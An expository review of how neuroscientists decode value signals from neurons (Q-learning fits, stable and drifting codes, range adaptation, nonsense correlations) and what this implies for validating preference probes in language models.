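# Neural value signals and the validation of value probes in learned models

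## What is being decoded when a value is decoded?

A neural value signal is brain activity that varies with how much something is worth to an animal, such as the juice a monkey expects after seeing a picture or the food a rat expects at the end of a maze arm. Neuroscientists look for these signals by recording single neurons or scanning people. They then fit a decoder, a statistical model that predicts a variable from the recorded activity. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained artificial networks, now do much the same with large language models. They call their decoders probes, and some predict which of two tasks a model will choose. Whether evidence about brains can justify trusting a probe of a model depends on what "value" means in each case, because the word has two senses.

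### Two senses of value

In neuroeconomics, the study of how brains choose between options, value is an estimate that belongs to one option in one situation. According to Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, it depends on the size of the reward, its probability, the delay before it comes and the effort it requires. The simplest version is expected value, the average reward an agent estimates it will get from an option, with each possible reward weighted by its probability. A ticket that pays $20 or nothing with equal chances has an expected value of $10. People differ in what they would pay for it, as *Neural Mechanisms of the Transformation from Objective Value to Subjective Utility* points out, and most value it at less than $10. An option's worth to a person also depends on that person's state. Someone who is hungry values food that they may find neutral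 or even unpleasant once they are full.

The other sense of value is what an agent favours over the long term. Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, call the momentary estimate "economic value" and contrast it with "core value", a stable belief about what is desirable that guides a person in many situations. Their example is someone who often gives to charity and cites altruism as the reason. They complained that neuroeconomics had mostly neglected why people value what they value. In their own imaging experiment, volunteers rated the importance of behaviours such as correcting injustice and how much they liked activities such as eating an apple. The activities engaged the usual economic-value network, while the behaviours engaged the medial prefrontal cortex and the dorsal striatum more strongly. Brosch and Sander called for a replication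 because no other imaging study had yet linked core values to the medial prefrontal cortex.

Core values in this sense are part of a person's self-image, which is too strict a requirement for a rat or a network. The looser term "internal values" can apply to all three. It refers to lasting states of a system that encode what the system favours and help cause its choices.

Reinforcement learning, the theory of how agents learn from reward, makes the difference between the two senses easy to see. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) describes an agent that starts with a reward function, which fixes its "intrinsic aims" (nourishment and safety, say) and gives each a weight. The agent then learns from experience the expected value of its actions, each of which is a sum over the different kinds of reward. The sum alone doesn't determine its parts. Suppose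 that a lever brings one rat food worth 0.6 and safety worth 0.3, and brings another rat food worth 0.2 and safety worth 0.7. A perfect decoder gives 0.9 for both rats, even though they would choose differently if they had to pick between food and safety.

A decoded value also depends on the agent's beliefs. Under the standard rule, the utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A decoded value of 0.5 therefore fits an animal that expects a large treat with 50% probability just as well as one that is sure of a treat half as good. To infer the lasting preference from the momentary estimate, a researcher has to vary the agent's beliefs, needs and location, and see what stays the same.

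### From rewards to choices

Many brain studies infer values with a small model called Q-learning. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, set it out for a task in which an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions. Each action has an action value, Q: the expected value of taking that action, updated from its past rewards. When the animal takes the action on trial t and receives reward R(t), its value changes by the rule

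Q(t+1) = Q(t) + α(R(t) − Q(t))

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward the animal received and the reward it expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error is added to the old value. The value of the action the animal did not take stays the same. With α = 0.1, which Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein used in their simulations, a value of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a reward of 1 and falls to 0.45 after no reward. Over many trials, Q becomes a weighted average of past rewards, in which each reward counts nine-tenths as much as the one after it.

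A second rule, the softmax, turns values into choices. For two actions it gives the probability of taking action 1 as

P(1) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(Q1 − Q2)))

Here β, the inverse temperature, sets how closely choice follows value. At β = 0 the animal picks at random, and at very large β it always takes the action with the higher value. Suppose Q1 = 0.9, Q2 = 0.5 and β = 2.5. The difference in value is 0.4, which multiplied by β gives 1, so P(1) is 0.73. If the animal then tries action 1 and gets nothing, Q1 drops to 0.81 and P(1) to about 0.68. These probabilities make up the animal's policy.

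*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) treats Q1 and Q2 as latent variables, quantities inferred from behaviour because they can't be observed directly. The researcher picks candidate settings for α and β, runs the learning rule through the actual choices and rewards, and records the model's probability for each choice the animal made. A computer repeats this with different settings until it finds those that make the animal's full sequence of choices most probable. The model's values at those settings are the estimates of Q1 and Q2 on each trial.

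The experimenter also has to set the reward R, usually to 1 for a drop of juice and 0 for none. This choice is an assumption about the animal's lasting preferences. The fitted values track how much juice the animal expects from each action, but they don't measure why juice matters to the animal or how much it matters relative to anything the experiment left out.

### What choices leave undetermined

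The softmax depends only on the difference between the values, so adding the same number to both doesn't change the choice probabilities. Values of 10.9 and 10.5 give P(1) = 0.73 again. So do −0.1 and −0.5, which would describe an animal that dislikes both actions and dislikes the second more. Doubling both values and halving β has no effect either, because 1.8 and 1.0 differ by 0.8, and 0.8 times 1.25 is still 1.

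More trials do not separate the scale of the values from β. If every reward counts as 2 instead of 1, and the starting values double too, the learning rule doubles every later value, and halving β gives exactly the same choice probabilities on every trial. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish an animal that cares more about juice but chooses more erratically from one that cares less but chooses more consistently. By convention, some modellers fix the size of the reward and estimate β, while others estimate a sensitivity to reward instead. In simulations, *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* found that models with the sensitivity parameter were generally easier to recover from data.

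Even with the convention, estimates can be inaccurate. Wilson and Collins advise modellers to simulate choices from known parameters and check that fitting recovers them. In their example with 1,000 trials, the fit recovered β well between about 1 and 10 and less well outside that range.

Recording from the brain does not by itself supply the missing zero point and unit of the value scale. Each neuron has its own resting rate and sensitivity, so a regression that allows for both will fit its spikes equally well with Q, Q + 10 or 2Q.

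Sripada separates two meanings of "value" in theories of choice. In standard expected utility theory, value is "preference-reflecting". It summarises consistent choices and implies only that the agent behaves as if it maximised something. In neuroeconomics, value is "preference-generating", a quantity that the agent represents and that helps to produce its choices. Choices alone can support the first kind of claim, but claiming that value helps to produce choices requires evidence from inside the agent, especially since some learning rules arrive at the same preferences without calculating the value of each option.

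### Turning pairwise choices into utilities

Researchers who study language models often skip the learning task and ask for choices directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the value systems of such models. They gave a model two short descriptions of states of the world and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first, and counted how often each option won. Their 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they used a sampling procedure to pick the comparisons likely to be most informative.

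They then fitted utilities, numbers that run higher for preferred options. If preferences are complete (the agent can rank any pair, ties included) and transitive (whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z), some set of numbers will reproduce the order. Many sets will: 1, 2 and 3 do the job as well as 1, 10 and 1,000. Real choices are noisy, and the noise helps to space the numbers out. In the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used, each option's utility varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

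P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x about 84 per cent of the time. The spacing rests on the assumed shape of the noise, and the zero and the unit are still free: add a constant to every μ, or multiply every μ and σ by the same positive number, and the predicted choices stay as they were.

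Animal researchers estimate similar quantities by offering a monkey a choice between a safe reward and a gamble, and finding the safe amount at which it chooses each equally often. The two options then have equal subjective value. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* describes a case in which this safe amount was larger than the gamble's average payout.

The kind of choice also matters. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models which outcome they would prefer, and class the answers as stated preferences. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had the model choose which of two tasks to complete, which is closer to revealed preference, inferred from choices rather than from what the chooser says. With either method, a common check is whether the fitted utilities predict comparisons left out of the fit. *When Preferences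 Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) required more than 85 per cent accuracy on such pairs, and all 28 of its fits passed. A pass means that one ranking summarises the answers well, but it doesn't show that the ranking motivates the model in any other setting.

### Fitting the decoder

Once each trial or option has an estimated value, researchers use regression to relate those values to neural activity. In single-neuron studies, they predict a neuron's spike count on each trial from the estimated Q1 and Q2 and test whether either coefficient differs significantly from zero. Because spikes are noisy, this test misses some real signals. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons that each encoded exactly one action value, the standard analysis identified 42 per cent of them.

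A decoder runs the regression the other way. It takes the spike counts of many neurons in one time window as a list of numbers x and predicts the value as w·x + b, which means multiplying each count by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant. Fitting chooses the weights that bring the predictions closest to the known values. With many neurons and few trials, some set of weights will fit almost anything, including noise. Researchers therefore often use ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and they judge the decoder only on trials held out from the fit.

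For a language model, x comes from the residual stream, the vector of activations that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Gilg and colleagues took this vector at the marker that ends the user's message, after the model had processed the whole task description. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the weights, 1,000 to set the strength of the ridge penalty and another 1,000 for testing, with test utilities from an independent round of choices. The utilities have an arbitrary zero and unit, which the constant b and the overall size of w carry over to the probe's scores, so a high score may mean that the model prefers one task to another, but it cannot show that the model likes either.

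A probe's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how it is tested. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tried to predict from a model's activations which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version of the paper reported 84.5 per cent accuracy for a linear probe. When Kirin measured again with the same model and data, accuracy on held-out pairs was about 61 per cent. Kirin also withdrew a claim that the model encodes preference as a comparison between replies. For a linear probe, w·(x₁ − x₂) equals w·x₁ − w·x₂, so scoring the difference between two replies is the same as scoring each one and subtracting. Results from such a probe therefore cannot show whether the model compares the replies or evaluates each one separately. The preferences being predicted were also a person's, and a network can contain information about what people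 like without having those preferences itself.

Gilg and colleagues make a related distinction between descriptive and evaluative representations. A system may represent ice cream as cold, which describes it, or as good, which evaluates it. An evaluative representation is an internal state that encodes how favourable something is to the system. A probe trained on utilities could score well by picking up descriptive features that correlate with the preferred options.

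### What "validate" could mean

People who say that brain research validates a probe may mean different things. Some may treat findings from brains as a standard, so that a probe gains support when what it finds in a model resembles what neuroscientists have found in animals. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports small sets of units that predict reward-related information and names them "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons", after brain cells that represent subjective value and cells that signal prediction errors.

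A more modest claim is that brains show such representations are possible. Stott and Redish describe neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area behind the eyes, whose firing varied with the subjective value of the reward on offer, regardless of the task's sensory and motor details. If a brain can represent value this way, a trained network might too. One candidate account that Gilg and colleagues raise is that models may represent how much they like their options, "much as humans do".

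Neuroscience may supply tests for value probes. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed that a neuron should count as encoding action values only if its activity fits the values from its own recording session better than it fits nearly all the values from sessions on other days. A researcher can apply a similar check to a language model without assuming that the model resembles a brain.

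## What do stable value signals in the brain show?

When neuroscientists call a value signal stable, they usually mean that its code is stable, so the same neurons, read with the same weights, carry the variable at different times. The value itself may still change, just as the temperature can change while a given height of mercury in a thermometer always stands for the same number of degrees. A value is stable if an outcome is worth as much to the animal on one occasion as on another. If a decoder fitted on Monday still works on Friday, the code has probably stayed the same, but the decoder would work just as well if the animal's liking for juice had halved in between. Since internal values are lasting states, a claim about them needs evidence about the value as well as the code.

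### A steady code for changing values

In 2019 Bilal Bari, Jeremiah Cohen and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a study of mice foraging for water. They used odours to train 36 mice to lick one of two tubes, according to Neuroscience News' *Study Advances Understanding of How Brains Remember Decisions*. The chance of water at each tube changed over time, so the mice had to remember their recent choices and the outcomes. The mice sometimes waited up to half a minute before choosing again. The researchers recorded more than 3,000 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

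Bari and colleagues related the firing to two quantities computed from the tubes' action values. Relative value is the difference between the action values, which sets the probability of each choice under the softmax rule. Total value is their sum, which the researchers linked to how quickly the mice responded. In Q-learning, both quantities stay constant until the next outcome, however long the mouse waits.

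Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex that signaled relative value also shifted their firing rates and stayed at the new level between choices. The total-value signal instead decayed slowly, with firing falling to half its peak after 15 seconds without a lick. Cohen suggested that the mouse might be forgetting how valuable its surroundings were, in which case its estimate of value would be falling. Alternatively, the estimate could stay the same while the neurons represent it with fewer spikes as time passes. Firing rates alone can't separate these explanations, but a real fall in the estimate should also change how quickly the mouse responds after a long wait.

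Bari and colleagues found only weak signals of relative and total value in the anterolateral motor cortex, an area that mice need to make these choices. An area can therefore be essential to a choice even if a decoder could read little value information from it. Medial prefrontal neurons that project to the dorsomedial striatum, a deeper structure linked to movement, did carry both signals. According to Neuroscience News' *How Value Decisions Are Coded Into Our Brains*, Ryoma Hattori and Takaki Komiyama also found persistent value signals in several parts of the brain, especially the retrosplenial cortex, which lies further back.

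But a persistent signal in this kind of task may not represent value. In *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues, 2026), mice turned a wheel left or right for rewards whose odds switched in blocks. Some neurons tracked perseveration, the tendency to repeat an action when another would pay better. Almost all of these neurons were in the anterior secondary motor cortex, so they don't account for the medial prefrontal signals. Still, recent choices and current values tend to be correlated, so a decoder fitted to one may pick up the other. Slow changes in firing can also correlate with slow changes in value by chance.

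### Stable and changing codes in the same neurons

In foraging tasks, values keep changing while the experimenter checks the neural code, so changes in value are mixed with changes in the code. Within a single trial, an animal can wait for a reward whose value is already fixed. Enel, Wallis and Rich (2020), in *Stable and dynamic representations of value in the prefrontal cortex*, showed two monkeys one of eight pictures for just under half a second. Each picture signaled one of four reward values, delivered either as juice at the end of the trial or as growth in an on-screen bar that the monkey later exchanged for juice. After a delay of 1.5 seconds, the monkey had to push a joystick left or right to get the reward, and the required direction was unrelated to the picture.

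Enel and colleagues pooled recordings from 44 sessions, which gave 798 units in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) and 315 in the anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal area. (A unit is a single neuron or a few whose signals can't be separated.) About three-quarters of the units encoded value at some point before the reward, but only 7 per cent of the OFC units and 10 per cent of the cingulate units did so for more than half of the delay.

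The main analysis was cross-temporal decoding, in which the researchers fitted a decoder at one moment of the trial and tested it at every other moment. If the code is stable, a decoder fitted half a second after the picture should still work a second later, whereas a changing code would limit it to times near the one at which it was fitted. With all the units included, the OFC code was fairly stable in the middle of the delay but changed quickly around the picture and the joystick cue. The cingulate code changed more throughout.

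They then looked for a stable value code in two ways. They projected the activity onto a few dimensions chosen to favour value over the passage of time, and they discarded units one by one to find the set that decoded value best across the whole delay. The best sets contained, on average, 107 of the OFC units and 71 of the cingulate units. Combining the two methods produced a decoder that worked throughout the delay, including during the joystick task. When they searched the same recordings for units whose code changed from moment to moment, they found those too. The stable and changing sets overlapped at chance level, so membership in one did not predict membership in the other. This does not show that the sets are two distinct kinds of neuron.

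Enel and colleagues used cross-validation to keep their search for a stable readout from inflating the result, so the readout is probably real. But the population allows many other readouts, and a researcher who wanted to argue that the code has no stable part could have found support in data from the same monkeys.

### Keeping value apart from choice

A code could also be stable because it carries something correlated with value, such as the animal's choice. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) offered two monkeys 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 drops of juice. To earn the juice, one monkey had to keep its gaze on a point for 4 seconds and the other for 6.5. Either could refuse an offer by looking away at any time. The researchers recorded 68 OFC units in one monkey and 342 in the other.

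Most units' firing depended on several variables. For each unit, Kimmel and colleagues regressed firing on the size of the offer, on whether the monkey accepted it, and on the expected reward, which is the offer if the monkey accepts and nothing if it refuses. The coefficients for one variable, one per unit, define a direction in a space with one axis per unit. A readout along one direction picks up none of a signal at 90° to it. When a signal's direction turns by a smaller angle, a fixed readout picks up a fraction of the signal equal to the cosine of that angle, which is 94 per cent at 20° but only 17 per cent at 80°.

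The directions for the three variables were at most modestly correlated, so another brain area could in principle read either the offer or the choice without the other. To control for the offer's appearance, the researchers sometimes replaced eight yellow icons with a single purple one worth the same eight drops. The neural response tracked the offer's value, not the number of icons.

Testing whether a direction is stable also requires a statistical control. Firing rates change smoothly, and a population of neurons has a limited number of independent activity patterns, so the direction at one moment will resemble the direction a moment later even if neither is related to the task. Kimmel and colleagues therefore generated surrogate data, which were synthetic firing rates with the same smoothness and number of patterns but no information about offers or choices. They called a period stable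 only if the directions within it were more alike than the surrogate data would produce.

By that standard, the direction for offer size was stable for about half a second, while the offer was on the screen. A weaker and very different direction then held for about three seconds. The choice direction was stable from about 1.5 seconds to the end of the trial. The choice signal appeared only after the typical time of refusal, so it more likely reflected the decision than caused it. The direction for expected reward was stable in one monkey, but the result was unclear in the other.

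One pair of monkeys had a value code that lasted through a whole trial, while the other pair had one that switched partway. Differences in method explain at least some of this contrast. Enel and colleagues searched for a combination of units that would last, while Kimmel and colleagues took the direction that best captured each variable at each moment and measured how long it stayed the same. The direction that best captures value in a population can change even if another direction, which captures it less well, lasts.

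### Across days, odours and months

*A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex during reward learning* (Ottenheimer, Hjort and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a code for value stays the same from one day to the next and with a new set of cues. Mice learned that one odour always brought a reward, another brought it half the time and a third never did. They also learned a second set of three odours with the same odds. The mice made no choices, but they licked in anticipation of the reward, and licked more for odours that were more likely to bring it.

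In five mice, the researchers recorded 5,332 neurons across prefrontal, motor and olfactory cortex and other regions. For each neuron that responded to the odours beyond what licking could explain, they compared 153 possible response patterns. The value pattern, in which responses in both sets of odours rise in proportion to the chance of reward, fitted best for 14 per cent of these neurons, whereas an even spread over the patterns would give less than 1 per cent. Another 35 per cent fitted best with a similar pattern, such as a response to only one or two of the odours that always brought reward. Ottenheimer and colleagues note that researchers using fewer cues could easily mistake these neurons for value neurons.

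For the comparison across days, they imaged the prelimbic area, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, in eight other mice. They tracked 371 neurons through all three days of training on the first odour set. A model fitted to each neuron's activity on the third day predicted its activity on the earlier days better than shuffled data did. In the five mice that learned both sets, models fitted to the first set did about as well on the second, which the mice had encountered on separate days.

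The results with new odours are more informative than the stability over three days. Each odour's odds of reward stayed the same throughout the experiment, so a neuron that simply responded to one smell would look just as stable as a neuron that tracked the smell's value. A neuron that responds alike to two unrelated smells with the same odds must be tracking something they share, which could be value. Recent rewards had little effect on most of these cells. Only 15 per cent of the value neurons in the electrode recordings were fitted better by a value that rose and fell with the mouse's recent rewards.

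The longest record comes from Zhang, Livi and colleagues (2024), who followed individual OFC cells for up to 40 weeks in mice choosing between juices (*The representation of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex is longitudinally stable*). In an earlier study of this kind of task, *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, mice smelled two odours at once, one from each side, and licked one of two spouts to choose. Each odour stood for a juice, and its concentration stood for the amount. In the 2024 study, different groups of cells encoded the value of one option, which option the mouse chose, and the value of the chosen option. For every cell and pair of sessions, the researchers checked whether the cell encoded the same variable both times and compared its activity profiles by cosine similarity. They found high stability with a modest drift, which they estimated would not disrupt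 the circuit within a mouse's lifetime.

Cosine similarity compares the shape of a response and ignores its size. If a cell fires 2, 4 and 6 spikes to three kinds of trial in one week and 1, 2 and 3 in another, the similarity is 1, but a decoder fitted in the first week would estimate every value in the second at half its earlier level. Testing whether a cell encodes the same variable also doesn't show whether the animal's preferences have stayed the same. *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex is Agnostic to the Variable Encoding Scheme* estimates a mouse's relative preference for two juices from the ratio of amounts at which it is indifferent between them. That ratio could change from 2:1 to 3:1 while a cell kept encoding the value of juice A.

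Stability over forty weeks on one task also doesn't establish stability across tasks. Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Economic Choices under Simultaneous or Sequential Offers Rely on the Same Neural Circuit*, argued that monkeys use the same OFC circuit whether two offers appear together or one after the other. But Knoll (2026), in *Behavioral perturbations of tuning dynamics in rat orbitofrontal cortex*, described it as unclear whether the encoding of single OFC neurons is stable across days and tasks.

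### Drift

Neurons in several parts of the brain gradually change what they respond to while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* (Muysers, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites reports of it from sensory cortex, association cortex and the hippocampus. A fixed readout can still work if the changes cancel out. For example, if it gives two neurons equal weight, and one loses two spikes while the other gains two, the sum is unchanged. Drift becomes a problem when the changes don't cancel, or when the readout has to keep adding new neurons.

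Muysers and colleagues imaged the medial prefrontal cortex of eight mice over 24 days. An odour told each mouse whether to turn left or right in a maze. A decoder fitted on the first day still predicted the turn on the last day, and about 15 randomly chosen neurons were enough for roughly 80 per cent accuracy. The neurons' maps of the maze drifted somewhat, with their correlation to the day 1 maps falling by about 0.006 a day, to around 0.5 at the end.

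These figures describe only the neurons that were active on every imaging day, just under half of the total. Neurons that fell silent are also evidence against stability, but testing a decoder only on neurons that stayed active leaves that evidence out. Ottenheimer and colleagues' comparison across days is similarly limited to neurons that the microscope can find in each session. In such studies, a neuron can drop out because it fell silent or because the researchers lost track of it.

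Stability may also depend on where a neuron sends its signals. *Projection-specific Routing of Odor Information in the Olfactory Cortex* tracked 87 neurons in mice over three sessions as the mice learned which odours were good and which were bad. Neurons projecting to the medial prefrontal cortex encoded this distinction more stably than neurons projecting back to the olfactory bulb. A region with low average stability could therefore still contain a group of neurons with dependable output.

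### When the scale changes

A neuron can fire only so fast. If it spreads its whole range of firing over the rewards currently on offer, it can mark small differences when the offers are small and still respond to large offers without reaching its limit. An extra drop of juice then adds fewer spikes when the range of offers is wide. Padoa-Schioppa described this range adaptation in the monkey OFC in 2009 (*Range-adapting representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*), and Kobayashi, Pinto de Carvalho and Schultz reported a similar adaptation of reward sensitivity the following year.

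A fixed decoder will misread such a neuron. Suppose that an idealised neuron fires 2 spikes a second for the worst offer of the day and 22 for the best. On Monday the offers run from 0 to 10 drops of juice, so the firing rate is r = 2 + 2v, where v is the number of drops. The researcher turns this round to get a decoder:

decoded v = (r − 2)/2

On Tuesday the offers range only from 0 to 4 drops, and the neuron's firing rate adapts to r = 2 + 5v. An offer of 3 drops produces 17 spikes, which the decoder reads as 7.5 drops. On Wednesday the offers go up to 20 drops and the rate becomes r = 2 + v, so an offer of 12 drops produces 14 spikes, which the decoder reads as 6 drops. The decoder therefore assigns a higher value to 3 drops on Tuesday than to 12 drops on Wednesday, and a researcher relying on it might conclude that the animal liked juice less on Wednesday.

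Within each of the three days, the decoder still ranks every offer correctly and its output correlates perfectly with value. Adding neurons doesn't solve the problem if they all rescale by the same factor. The direction of the code then stays the same, so the angle between one day's direction and the next is zero and the code appears stable. If neurons rescale by different factors, the direction changes as well.

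The experiments of Enel, Kimmel, Ottenheimer and their colleagues could not have detected any of this, because each used one set of rewards throughout. The usual remedy is to refit the decoder for each range, but then values can no longer be compared between days, and a claim about lasting preferences depends on that comparison.

Changing the goods on offer can change which good a neuron encodes, as well as the scale of its response. *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions* (Xie and Padoa-Schioppa, 2016) reports that OFC neurons remapped to different goods when the choice context changed, while the division of labour between cells in the circuit persisted. A decoder that assumed a cell encoded apple juice would fail once that cell had remapped to another drink.

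### When learning changes the signal

Learning can change how the value decoded from neurons behaves, even when the neurons encode value as strongly as before. In the preprint *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) followed four rats in a maze with three Y-shaped patches, each with two food ports. Alternating between a patch's two ports lowered the chance of food there, and the chance recovered once the rat moved to another patch. At first the rats relied on recent rewards. After several days they had learned the rule and often left a good patch right after being fed, briefly visited a poorer one and returned.

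The researchers recorded 70 to 500 medial prefrontal neurons at a time and decoded "switch value" from them, a comparison of the rat's current patch with the best alternative in which higher numbers favour a move. On the first day, finding food in a newly entered patch lowered the decoded switch value, as if the rat had found a reason to stay. In later sessions, the same event raised it, because the rat now expected the patch to run down. The average strength with which single neurons encoded value did not change over this period, so a researcher who checked only whether value was still decodable would have missed the reversal.

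In three of the four rats, the decoded switch value also dropped more in late sessions as the animal entered a new patch, before it could know whether food was there. Sun and colleagues estimated value with a behavioural model that included the depletion rule, so the change could have come from the model through the decoder's training. To prevent this, they excluded all trials on which rats changed patches from that training. This protects the result about entering a patch better than the result about food, because the food result also depends on the next trial, when the rat stays.

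Most of the stable codes came from animals that already knew their task well. Ottenheimer and colleagues saw the number of odour neurons more than double within the first session of training, and Muysers and colleagues found less stable maps in mice that had not yet learned the rule. Enel and colleagues suggest that long training may turn a weak, changing code into a more stable one. If so, the stability of a code in a laboratory animal partly reflects how long the animal has practised, and codes for newer or rarer choices may be less stable.

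### From a stable code to a stable value

A stable code can be read out with fixed weights. Kimmel and colleagues describe how a brain could do this. One group of neurons would add up signals from another through synapses of constant strength, and the right strengths would pick out one variable from the mixture. These synapses could change slowly during learning and then stay fixed. A code that changed every few hundred milliseconds would need readout weights that changed just as fast. A researcher can likewise fit a decoder to a stable code once and reuse it, provided that the range of rewards and the task stay the same.

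Neural signals for things other than value can be just as stable. In Ottenheimer and colleagues' mice, neurons tied to licking kept that role across days, as the odour neurons did, and Muysers and colleagues' maze neurons mostly tracked position. The odour task also does not settle whether its value neurons encode value, because better odds of reward also increase motivation and arousal. Ottenheimer and colleagues warn that the similar signals they found in every region could hide such differences.

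Finding a stable signal also doesn't show that anything in the brain reads it. Enel and colleagues found their lasting readout with a computer search, which doesn't show that any neuron has the same weights. If another area does use the signal, it may use it for something other than choosing, as Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) argue for rats in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*.

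Evidence of a stable value is harder to find, partly because experimenters keep their animals thirsty or hungry. Ottenheimer and colleagues restricted the mice's water and held them at about 85 per cent of their normal weight, and Sun and colleagues did much the same with the rats' food. This deprivation kept the reward valuable in every session. To separate a lasting preference from sustained thirst, experimenters would have to let the animals drink their fill, record the same neurons, and see how far the decoded value falls and whether it returns when the animals are thirsty again.

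## Can slow drift make an unrelated neuron look like a value neuron?

The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a 2021 satire in which the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported that 70 per cent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. The price and the firing rates both changed slowly, and two unrelated series that change slowly often appear to move together. The statistician Udny Yule called these "nonsense correlations" in 1926. His example was a link between mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England.

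In value studies, firing rates drift as an animal tires or drinks its fill, and as the electrode shifts in the tissue. Action values also change slowly, because each is a running average of past rewards. Serial correlation is the tendency of a measurement to resemble the ones just before it. When both the firing and the value have it, the usual test for a value neuron is unreliable.

### Why the usual test fails

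The usual test divides a neuron's regression coefficient by its standard error, which estimates how far the coefficient would stray from zero by chance. The neuron counts as a value neuron if the result, the t-value, is above about 2 or below about −2. The standard error shrinks as trials accumulate because its formula treats each trial as independent evidence. When trials are serially correlated, each one mostly repeats the one before it, so the formula underestimates how much the coefficient varies by chance.

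Suppose a session has 200 trials in four stretches of 50. At the start of each stretch, an unrelated neuron and an action value both jump to new random levels and stay there. Under a test that treats the 200 trials as independent, any correlation beyond about ±0.14 is significant. But the session contains only four independent pairs of levels. If the levels come from normal distributions, the correlation between four such pairs is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1, so the neuron passes the test about 86 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent.

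Longer sessions can make this worse. With 400 trials in four stretches of 100, there are still only four pairs, but the cutoff falls to about ±0.10 and the unrelated neuron passes 90 per cent of the time. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks in a simulated task, the error rate didn't fall. They note that the error rate should rise with the number of trials for neurons whose firing rates follow a random walk.

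Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, argues that a correlation between two time series has to hold across repeats of the whole experiment, not just across time points in one session. He simulated ten drifting neurons and an unrelated behavioural variable over 200 trials. The standard regression test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations.

Testing a decoder on held-out trials doesn't solve the problem either, because slow drift makes those trials correlated with the neighbouring trials used for fitting. When Harris held out trials at random, the decoder appeared to predict the unrelated variable in every simulation. Holding out stretches of consecutive trials reduced this false positive rate to 54 per cent for a variable that switched between two states in blocks, and to 92 per cent for one that varied continuously. Fitting only on earlier trials and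 predicting later ones reduced it to 1 per cent for the first variable, but only to 61 per cent for the second.

### Unrelated neurons that pass

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein measured how badly slow drift could distort the search for action-value neurons in the striatum. They simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates started at 2.5 spikes a second and changed by a small random step on each trial. They then paired the neurons at random with action values from a separate simulation of Q-learning. The standard analysis classed 42 per cent of the neurons as action-value neurons, when just under 10 per cent should pass by chance (5 per cent for each of the two action values).

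The analysis found the same share, 42 per cent, among simulated neurons that did encode an action value, so a researcher who saw that figure in a real recording couldn't tell from it alone whether the neurons encoded value or merely drifted.

Real neurons may not drift like a random walk, so Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein repeated the analysis with recordings from two unrelated experiments. In one, a monkey controlled a brain-machine interface, and 36 per cent of its motor cortex neurons passed as action-value neurons for a task it had never performed. In the other, anaesthetised rats heard tones, and 23 per cent of their auditory cortex neurons passed. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also compared recordings from the rat basal ganglia, the group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum, with simulated values unrelated to the rats' behaviour, and 43 per cent of the neurons passed.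 Published studies had reported action-value signals in roughly 10 to 40 per cent of striatal neurons, depending on the significance threshold.

Earlier researchers tried to correct for drift, for example by shuffling spike counts within each block or adding the counts from recent trials to the regression. Neither method removed all the false positives in Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's tests. Another approach is to run each block twice and discard neurons that fire differently the second time. The threshold used should have let through 2 per cent of neurons, but 18 per cent of the random-walk neurons and 12 per cent of the motor cortex neurons passed.

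### Comparing a session with other sessions

One remedy, session permutation, compares a neuron's fit to the values from its own session with its fit to values from sessions on other days. The neuron's drift is the same in every comparison, so the t-values from the other sessions show how large a correlation the drift can produce by chance. In simulations, the test identified about 10 per cent of random-walk neurons as value neurons, the rate expected by chance.

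Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then analysed 214 neurons from the basal ganglia recordings in each of three phases of the task, using the values from the rats' actual sessions. The standard regression classed 32 per cent as action-value neurons, while session permutation classed 3.6 per cent. At the strict threshold they used, about 2 per cent would pass by chance.

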